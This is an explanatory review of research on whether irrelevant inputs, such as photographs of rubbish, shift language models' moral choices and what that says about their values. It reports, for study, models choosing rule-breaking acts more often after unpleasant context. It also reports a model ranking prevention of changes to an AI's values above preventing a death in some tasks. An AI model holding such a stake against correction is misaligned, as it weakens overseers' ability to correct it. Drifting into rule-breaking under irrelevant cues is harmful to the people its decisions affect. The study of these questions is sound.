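A tester could assign recollections at random to test whether they affect the model's choices. After the model sees a picture, the tester would replace its recollection with one written for a different picture. If the choices follow the tone of the inserted text, the recollection affects them, but if they follow the original picture, the recollection is mostly a by-product. Some conversations should also include the picture with no recollection.

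### Word association

A simpler explanation is that words or ideas in the input make related ones more likely in the answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). When they gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver".

They tested 13 GPT and Llama models on 109 prompts of this kind, each paired with a control prompt that left out the unrelated concept. Software judged which of the two continuations was closer in meaning to the concept. Without leakage, the continuation of the prompt containing the concept should be closer about half the time. It was closer in 61 to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the software. Llama models trained to follow instructions usually leaked more than versions without that training.

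Some of this leakage may be reasonable. GPT-4o gave "landscape architect" as the job of someone who likes green, and people who mention a preference before a job usually do so for a reason. An earlier paper, *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), found that recent context similarly affects how models interpret words. After a sentence that used "post" to mean a job, ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna gave more job-related associations for the word.

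In both studies the models answered in words, so an association could appear directly in the answer. In a forced-choice test, an association could affect the choice only through the wording of the options. An unpleasant photograph might make a model more likely to choose whichever act the prompt describes in unpleasant terms, which is often the one that breaks a moral rule.

A tester can check whether word association is responsible by reversing which option sounds unpleasant. Helping the hit-and-run victim could involve cleaning up blood and vomit, while driving on could lead to a sunny beach. If word association is responsible, the photograph of rubbish should now push the model towards helping. If the photograph instead makes the model care less about moral rules, it should still push the model towards driving on.

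### Playing a role or predicting people

A model might also answer as a character who has had an unpleasant experience. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain how training could lead to this. A model first learns to predict text written by people. To predict what someone will do next, it often needs information about their emotional state, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Later training teaches the model to respond as an AI assistant, which they compare to a character in a novel.

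This argument is based on how models are made rather than on an experiment, but some behaviour in other studies fits it. In the study by D'Avenia and Basile, Llama often answered political questions as if it were the president in the added paragraph. Shaw and colleagues used stories about "you", which invite a model to play the person in the story.

The model could instead be predicting what people in general would do after such an experience. Qwen3-4B may have been doing this when it wrote that the user might be in a bad mood. Under both explanations, the shift should depend on who had the experience, even though the words in a story are nearly the same whether it is about "you" or a stranger.

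The tester can distinguish role-playing from prediction by giving the "you" in the prompt an unusual character, such as a paramedic who stays calm whatever happens. The shift should shrink if the model is playing the role, but remain if it is predicting what most people would do.

To test the prediction explanation more directly, the tester can ask the model in separate conversations how each photograph would affect most people's choices. If the explanation is right, the photographs with the largest predicted effects should produce the largest shifts, even if they are not the most unpleasant. For example, if the model predicts that people become more helpful after seeing a flooded town, a photograph of a flood should raise the rule-following score, even though it is as unpleasant as a photograph of rubbish.

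### Emotion-like representations

An unpleasant input might also activate a representation of disgust or fear inside the model, which could influence the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found representations of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector.

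The vectors seemed to respond to meaning as well as to particular words. For example, their response to a message about taking a painkiller changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though the messages differed only in the number.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affected the model's stated preferences. They listed 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables, and had the model choose between them in pairs. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

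This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly. But they added the emotion to one of the options, not to unrelated material earlier in the prompt. They also found that the vectors tracked whatever emotion was relevant at each point in the text, with no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the assistant. A photograph of rubbish could affect the answer to a later question in this way only if the model drew on its representation of the photograph while answering. The researchers stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

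Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, criticises research on emotion representations for using text with explicit emotion words, because a representation might then be detecting the word "devastated" rather than the emotion. The painkiller test partly answers this objection. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* avoids the problem by using input texts without emotion words. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found such representations in several model families besides Claude.

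In a model with public parameters, a tester can find the vector for disgust and remove it while the model processes the moral question. If this mechanism is responsible, removing the disgust vector should shrink the photograph's effect much more than removing a random vector of the same size. Adding the disgust vector without the photograph should also lower the score.

### One story in four versions

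One experiment can distinguish between several of these explanations by varying a story's words, its emotional meaning and who it is about. The table shows whether each explanation predicts a shift compared with a neutral story.

| Version of the story | Word association | Role-playing or predicting people | Emotion-like representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| You walk past a stinking heap of rubbish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
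| A stranger in another country walks past it | Yes | Little or none | Yes |
| You open your fridge after two weeks without power | Smaller | Yes | Yes |
| You laugh at a comedy set on a filthy, stinking dump | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |

The third version is the least decisive because a warm fridge can suggest rotten food even if the text never mentions it, so word association could still have some effect. The tester would also need many stories of each kind, for the same reason that one photograph is not enough.

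### Pictures that the model processes anyway

A picture is part of the context even when it is irrelevant. *ENTRAP-VL* calls the tendency of context to influence a model's output "contextual entrainment", and provides 1,500 test items for studying it in vision-language models, but no measurements. This tendency could explain why adding any picture changes a score, as the plain wall did in the invented example, but not why a picture of rubbish would lower the score more than a picture of a clean street.

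Evidence from inside the model can be misleading. Researchers often treat high similarity between a model's internal representations of a picture and a text as a sign that the model has combined their content. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the vectors for the picture with random noise in 13 models. Accuracy on questions about pictures fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the usual similarity scores did not reliably fall. High similarity between the representations of a photograph of rubbish and a moral question would therefore not show that the photograph influenced the answer.

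Changing the picture and measuring the answers is more informative. The tester can cut each photograph into small squares and shuffle them, which keeps the colours but destroys the scene. If the shuffled photographs of rubbish still lower the score more than those of a clean street, the cause is probably colour or texture. The tester can also replace each photograph with a written description. If the description has the same effect, the explanation does not depend on how the model processes images.

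### Reproducing published psychology

Models may also shift because they have learned from published research that people do. When Zheng repeated Kuhnen and Knutson's original analysis, pleasant pictures raised the models' share of stock choices by about 5 points compared with neutral ones, and unpleasant pictures lowered it by about 6. The result in people was similar, but the 2011 paper may well have been in the models' training data, and Zheng's prompts follow its procedure closely. The models could therefore reproduce the finding whether or not it is true of people.

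Evidence suggests that models produce such effects too readily. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues describe, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects reported in 156 published studies. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. These maximum figures may come from different models, but they suggest that an effect in a model is weak evidence that people show it. The effects also tended to be larger in models than in people.

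Some models do not exaggerate the effect an input has on people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models' ratings of the accuracy of political headlines with those of 522 people. Some headlines came with a label showing an AI system's assessment of their accuracy. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma 2 9B's, and 16.8% in Llama 3.2 3B's.

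That Llama model also had the largest shift in the study by Shaw and colleagues. The label was relevant to the question, so the result does not show that Llama was copying a published effect of an unrelated cue. It may instead respond strongly to whatever is in the prompt. The percentages also depend on how much the ratings vary for other reasons, so they do not measure only how far the label moved the ratings.

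A resemblance to human results is therefore weak support for any of the other mechanisms, because a model that had only learned the published studies would show the same resemblance. But copying does not explain every result. Published studies of disgust mostly reported harsher moral judgments, while the models that Shaw and colleagues tested became more likely to choose the rule-breaking act themselves.

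Researchers could test this explanation by inventing an effect. They would train one copy of a model on fictional papers reporting that pictures of blue doors make people more honest, and another copy on papers reporting the opposite. If pictures of blue doors then shifted the two copies' choices in opposite directions, that would show that a model can acquire an effect from published reports of it. It would not prove that any earlier shift arose this way.

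### Choosing a shift large enough to explain

More than one mechanism may contribute to a shift, so a useful experiment estimates how much of the effect each change removes. This is hard when the effect is small. Suppose removing the disgust vector halves the 0.7-point effect of the rubbish, a reduction of 0.35 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the reduction is about 0.4, and the test would detect it only about 14% of the time. Using the same photographs in both conditions would help, but probably not enough.

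A larger shift is easier to study. Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 12.7 points compared with neutral ones, so halving the effect would change the score by more than 6 points. Qwen3-4B's parameters are also public, and a tester needs access to them to remove a vector. An explanation found in Qwen3-4B might not hold for other models, but it would provide specific predictions to test on them.

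## Deciding what a confirmed shift says about a model's values

Suppose the preregistered test confirms that photographs of rubbish lower a model's rule-following score by 0.7 percentage points more than photographs of clean streets do. People could accept that figure, and even agree on the mechanism behind it, but still disagree about whether the model has values in the sense of lasting priorities. There are four main readings:

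- **No stable values.** The model's answers depend on the situation, and no lasting priority lies behind them.
- **Stable values, sometimes badly applied.** The model has priorities, but an irrelevant input can distort a particular answer, as tiredness might distort a fair judge's.
- **A lawful pattern.** The stable thing is the way the model's answers change from one kind of situation to another.
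- **Answers built on the spot.** The model had no answer waiting to be measured, and it put one together from whatever the question made prominent.

These readings lead to different predictions.

| Reading | When someone points out that the input is irrelevant | Across related questions | In actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable values | The answer may move either way | Shifts do not fit together | Actions have little connection with stated answers |
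| Badly applied values | The model returns to its usual answer | Shifts mostly affect close choices | Actions follow the usual answer |
| Lawful pattern | The shift may remain | Similar inputs cause similar shifts | Actions shift with the same inputs |
| Built on the spot | The result depends on how the reminder is worded | Shifts depend on how each question is asked | Actions follow if they present the choice in a similar way |

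More than one reading of a shift can be right. If a model reliably becomes more willing to break rules after unpleasant pictures, the shift is predictable, but it is still an error.

### The case against stable character

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Gilbert Harman wrote in 1999 that "there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense" (abstract on PhilArchive). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, John Doris argued in his 2002 book *Lack of Character* that we should stop explaining behaviour by broad traits such as honesty. Their position is called situationism.

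The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes how Harman and Doris concluded that most people lack compassion as a general trait. They argued that if most people were compassionate, experiments would show them helping whenever someone needed help, whatever the trivial details of the situation. But in one experiment, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped to pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. In another, 70% of people who were alone tried to help a woman who seemed to have been hurt in the next room, compared with 7% of those who were with a stranger who ignored her.

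Doris accepts that people behave similarly when the same situation recurs, but he thinks they lack consistency across different situations that call for the same trait. People might therefore have "local" traits, such as honesty in a courtroom but not in a bar. A language model could easily fit this description, since it usually gives the same answer when a tester repeats a prompt but may give a different one when the context changes.

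The human evidence has problems. According to the encyclopedia, the dime study had trouble replicating, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. The stranger's behaviour was arguably relevant, because someone who stays calm may know that there is no emergency. Gopal Sreenivasan argues more generally in *Errors about errors* (2002) that such experiments are inadequate tests of a trait, partly because the person in the experiment may not see the situation as the experimenter does. The same problem arises when a model treats a photograph that the experimenter considers irrelevant as a clue to what the user wants.

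Situationism is most plausible for language models when the shifts are large. A shift of 0.7 points means that nearly all of the model's answers stayed the same. Even Qwen3-4B, whose score fell by 12.7 points after unpleasant stories in the study by Shaw and colleagues, still favoured the rule-following act 86% of the time in clear-cut cases, which is hard to explain if its answers have no stable basis. Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts on Reddit posts fit situationism better, since adding an unpleasant story roughly halved how often it blamed only the narrator.

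### The reply that virtue is rare

Many defenders of character accept that most people fail these tests. DePaul replied to Harman that the results are roughly what Plato would have predicted, because classical philosophers never thought that most people were virtuous. On this view, a few people may have developed a reliable compassion that most lack.

Shaw and colleagues apply this reply to models. In stories, bad experiences often serve as an excuse for bad behaviour, so good behaviour under adverse conditions may be rare in training text. A model trained to predict probable text would then be less likely to behave well after an unpleasant story, and later training would have to counteract this. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

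The reply defends the idea of virtue better than it defends any particular model. A company needs to know whether its own model makes moral choices reliably, so it helps little that some other model might. But the reply does suggest that training could make a model's moral choices more reliable.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models have stable preferences but apply them badly. It analyses single-token choices with a standard economic method that infers how much a chooser values each option from the probability of choosing it. The models' choices were coherent about economic content, such as the trade-off between risk and average return. Their main failures came from economically irrelevant features of the question.

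### Stable patterns of change

Psychologists had their own dispute about personality and settled part of it with a compromise. Mischel and Shoda (1995) argue in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that the way a person's behaviour changes between situations can itself be a stable part of their personality. They describe these patterns as "if … then" relations. For example, one child becomes aggressive when warned by an adult, and another when teased by a peer.

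Their evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The researchers recorded behaviour in five situations, including teasing by another child and praise from an adult. They adjusted each child's scores for how children typically behaved in each situation. If children differed only in their general level of aggression, the remaining variation between situations would be noise and would not recur.

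The researchers then compared each child's profile in two separate samples of the same situations. One child was unusually aggressive after adult warnings in both samples, and that child's two profiles correlated at 0.89. Another child's two profiles correlated at 0.49. Mischel and Shoda chose these two cases as illustrations, so the figures do not show how stable the average child's profile was.

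A tester could use the same method on models by measuring how rubbish, spoiled food, insults, illness and loud noise shift each model's answers, then repeating the test with new examples and questions. Subtracting the average shift across all models would remove the effects they share. A model has its own stable pattern if its remaining shifts are similar in both tests, but if they are unrelated, the differences between models are probably noise or depend on the particular examples.

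Some research already describes models in this way. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports consistent links between situations and behaviour in models' internal activity. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the personality a model's dialogue conveyed changed systematically with its assigned role and style, even when the instructions described the same personality. The paper stresses that this does not mean models have personality in the psychological sense. An assigned role is also a good reason to write differently, so neither result shows that irrelevant inputs have systematic effects.

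Finding a lawful pattern would let a company predict when a model is likely to go wrong, but it would not show that the model's values are good. Nor would it refute Harman and Doris, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person's stable patterns could be narrow or could be vices.

### Answers built on the spot

In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Some of the best evidence came from his earlier experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein on bets. Many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. People seem to focus more on the chance of winning when they choose, and more on the size of the prize when they set a price. If they had been reporting values they already held, both methods should have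 ranked the bets the same way.

It is more useful to check whether different ways of asking lead a language model to the same answer than whether it builds the answer on the spot. In one sense it always does build the answer on the spot, because it calculates each one afresh from the prompt. But a calculator also works afresh each time, and it always gives the same answer to the same sum.

The evidence is mixed on whether models express the same values in different kinds of test. In Barmettler's Swiss study, leading models agreed more with the Social Democrats on a questionnaire, but more with a centrist party when they voted on referendums. The two tests covered different proposals, so these results don't clearly contradict each other. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, the models' numerical ratings closely matched the decisions they stated in their own words.

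Slovic's argument applies best to unfamiliar or difficult choices. A model could have a firm view on helping a hit-and-run victim but not on a dilemma in which both acts break a rule. The tester should therefore ask each question in several ways and report results for clear-cut and difficult questions separately.

### Proper sensitivity and error

A model with good values should change its answer when the relevant facts change. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 difficult dilemmas from MoralChoice, which Shaw and colleagues also used. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and the third made the victims members of "your family".

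Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act. In the survey of people, relationships produced the largest shift (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3), whereas the average model responded most to consequences.

Part of the models' shift could have come from a loss of decisiveness. Most models usually followed the rule in the original dilemmas, so anything that weakened their preferences would have moved them towards breaking it. Sauter and Schirmer included no irrelevant changes for comparison. However, a loss of decisiveness should have most affected the models that followed the rules most strictly, and the shifts were about the same size regardless of strictness. The relationship variation also mostly replaced words instead of adding text.

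It is harder to say whether the shifts were justified. Suffering is relevant to the choice, but a careful judge who already knew about it might not treat a description of screams as a further reason to kill. Some people think family ties can justify breaking a rule, while others think morality requires impartiality. Sauter and Schirmer describe three possible policies for models but do not choose among them: refusing to answer moral dilemmas, applying rules consistently, or weighing circumstances as people do.

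Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to context as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the people surveyed on only 35% of the 20 dilemmas they judged, but vivid suffering tended to shift its answers on the same dilemmas where it shifted theirs, with a correlation of 0.61. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the dilemmas, but its correlation was only 0.50. With only 20 dilemmas, the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance.

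A tester can separate sensitivity from error by adding relevant and irrelevant inputs to the same questions. Suppose a good reason shifts one model's answers by 12 points and a photograph of rubbish shifts them by 1. That model distinguishes between the two inputs much better than a model whose answers shift by 12 and 10 points. A third model whose answers shift by 1 point in both cases barely responds to good reasons. The relevant inputs should include reasons for and against the rule-breaking act, so that the tester does not mistake a general drift in one direction for good judgment.

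### Pointing out the irrelevant input

If a model has stable values but applied them badly, it should correct itself once someone points out the mistake. Experiments that warn the model in advance already provide some evidence. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, telling Qwen3-4B to ignore irrelevant context removed most of the effect of unpleasant stories. With the same instruction, the effect on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B grew slightly relative to a baseline with no story. Badly applied values therefore explain the shift in Qwen better than the shifts in the other two models.

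A more direct test would be to tell the model, after it answers, that a computer picked the photograph at random, and then ask the moral question again. But some models change their answer whenever a user questions it, so the tester also needs to do this in cases where the photograph made no difference.

Suppose a distractor changed the model's usual answer on 40 questions and left it unchanged on another 40. If the reminder reverses 30 answers in the first group and 4 in the second, the model is probably correcting an error. If it reverses about 18 in each, the reminder is just making the model less certain. The tester should use repeated runs to find the 40 affected questions and fresh runs to test the reminder, because some answers that changed by chance would change back without it. Asking the same questions again without the reminder would show how many.

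### Coherent choices and utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that models have stable values. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled answers repeatedly.

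They then fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If the fitted utilities predict choices they were not fitted to, the model's choices are coherent.

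Larger models' choices were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in models. Some of these values are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

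They also put long software-engineering logs before the questions as an irrelevant input, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly stable. This is good evidence against the idea that any unrelated text makes a model's values collapse. But the logs were not emotional, and a high correlation can hide moderate changes. If an added text shifted each utility at random, typically by a fifth of the standard deviation across outcomes, the utilities with and without the text would still have a correlation of about 0.98.

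*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether such utilities stay the same when the task changes. Five models compared 50 outcomes either without a task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61% of the outcomes ranked significantly differently between at least two tasks.

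The trade-offs between outcomes varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in the task where it was highest as in the task where it was lowest. Noise alone would push this figure above 1 because it compares the extremes of five estimates, and a ratio can change greatly when one of the utilities is close to zero. Two tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some of these changes affected important comparisons. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

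Some of the shifts were systematic. In a separate test of preferences between countries, all five models leaned more towards the Global South than their own average when writing a video script, and more towards the Global North when they had no task. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a bare question is also a context, not a neutral baseline. Their results fit values that vary predictably with context better than an absence of values. But a writing task may be relevant to the values expressed, because the model may be predicting what the user would want to say, and the study does not separate this from a change in the model's own preferences.

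Mazeika and colleagues are right that models' choices are quite structured. The broad order of a model's preferences seems fairly stable, but an exact exchange rate between lives should not count as a fixed property of the model when it was measured in one context.

### Whether actions follow

A model's answers may be coherent and still have little influence on what it does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. These were still stated choices, so they don't show how the models would act.

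In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first measured seven models' preferences over religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

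Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7 to 53.6%). The test could detect changes in quality, because an instruction to make a strong effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that a preference in forced choices need not motivate a model's work, but it does not show that models' values never affect their actions. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without a sponsor. Developers generally want a model to translate a document equally well whatever the sponsor funds, so a lack of effect can reflect good training.

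For the photograph test, the action should be closer to the original question. Testers could show a photograph of rubbish to an agent that processes accident reports, then record whether it alerts the emergency services. If the photograph changes the agent's stated choices but not its alerts, the shift matters mainly to people who design value tests. If both change in the same way, that is stronger evidence that the photograph affects the priorities behind the model's behaviour.

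### How reliable a single score is

Value benchmarks usually test each model in one context. Suppose that several models' true scores, averaged over many irrelevant contexts, have a variance of 4, so their standard deviation is 2 points. Each irrelevant context adds a variance of 1 because it shifts some models more than others, and chance adds another 1. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences between models. For one reading of each model, it is:

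4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67

If the tester takes one reading in each of five contexts and averages them, both sources of error shrink by a factor of five:

4 / (4 + 1/5 + 1/5) = 0.91

Five readings in the same context would reduce only the chance variation, giving a reliability of 4 / (4 + 1 + 1/5) = 0.77. More readings in that context could not raise it above 0.80.

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If the variance between them were 1 instead of 4, the same errors would reduce the reliability of one reading to 0.33. Leading models that all score close to 100% may therefore be hard to rank, even if each model's score varies little between readings. The tester should also report the error in each model's score. In this example, the standard deviation of the error is 1.4 points for one reading and 0.6 for the average of five.

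Averaging across contexts is right if the differences between them are errors, but it discards useful information if the differences follow a regular pattern. Mischel and Shoda compare it to studying only the climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it isn't enough to forecast the weather. For example, a model that scores 90% in all five contexts has the same average as one that scores 98% in four and 58% in the fifth. The second model could be the better choice for a company that never uses the fifth context, but dangerous for one that does.

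A benchmark's results should therefore include the score in each context as well as the average, along with a description of the contexts. High reliability would still not prove that the test measures values, because answering habits can produce equally reliable scores.

### What to do before deploying a model

A company should test the model in the setting where it will work, with the kinds of material users are likely to add. The importance of a shift depends partly on how often that material appears. Suppose a service makes a million moral choices a year and 1% of them follow unpleasant material. A shift of 0.7 percentage points would add about 70 rule-breaking choices a year, while a shift of 12.7 points would add about 1,270.

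Shaw and colleagues suggest gathering the facts in one step and making the decision in another, with a prompt that contains only the core facts. This could remove an irrelevant photograph of rubbish, but it might also remove something relevant. They also recommend particular caution in settings such as mental health counselling, where models will often encounter unpleasant material. In counselling, though, a user's distress is usually relevant, so the prompt needs to include it. Shaw and colleagues argue that the people who design, deploy and use the system are responsible for these choices, not the model.

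Developers can also try to change how a model responds to context. Sauter and Schirmer extracted a pattern of internal activity linked to each of their three variations, then added or subtracted it in Llama-3.1-8B. This increased or reduced the model's sensitivity, but lowered its scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to relationships than a personal assistant. They did not test whether the method also reduces the effect of irrelevant inputs.

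Training may be a more general remedy. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and Fernandes (2026) trained models to keep their probability estimates fixed and choose the action with the best expected result. In some problems they replaced necessary information with irrelevant text, to test whether the models detected that something was missing. Training made the models' decisions substantially more coherent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to new subjects and wordings. This suggests that developers can correct some errors of application, although the training may have given the models consistent priorities they lacked before. A developer who trains a model to ignore photographs of rubbish should also check that it still responds to a photograph of paramedics treating the victim.
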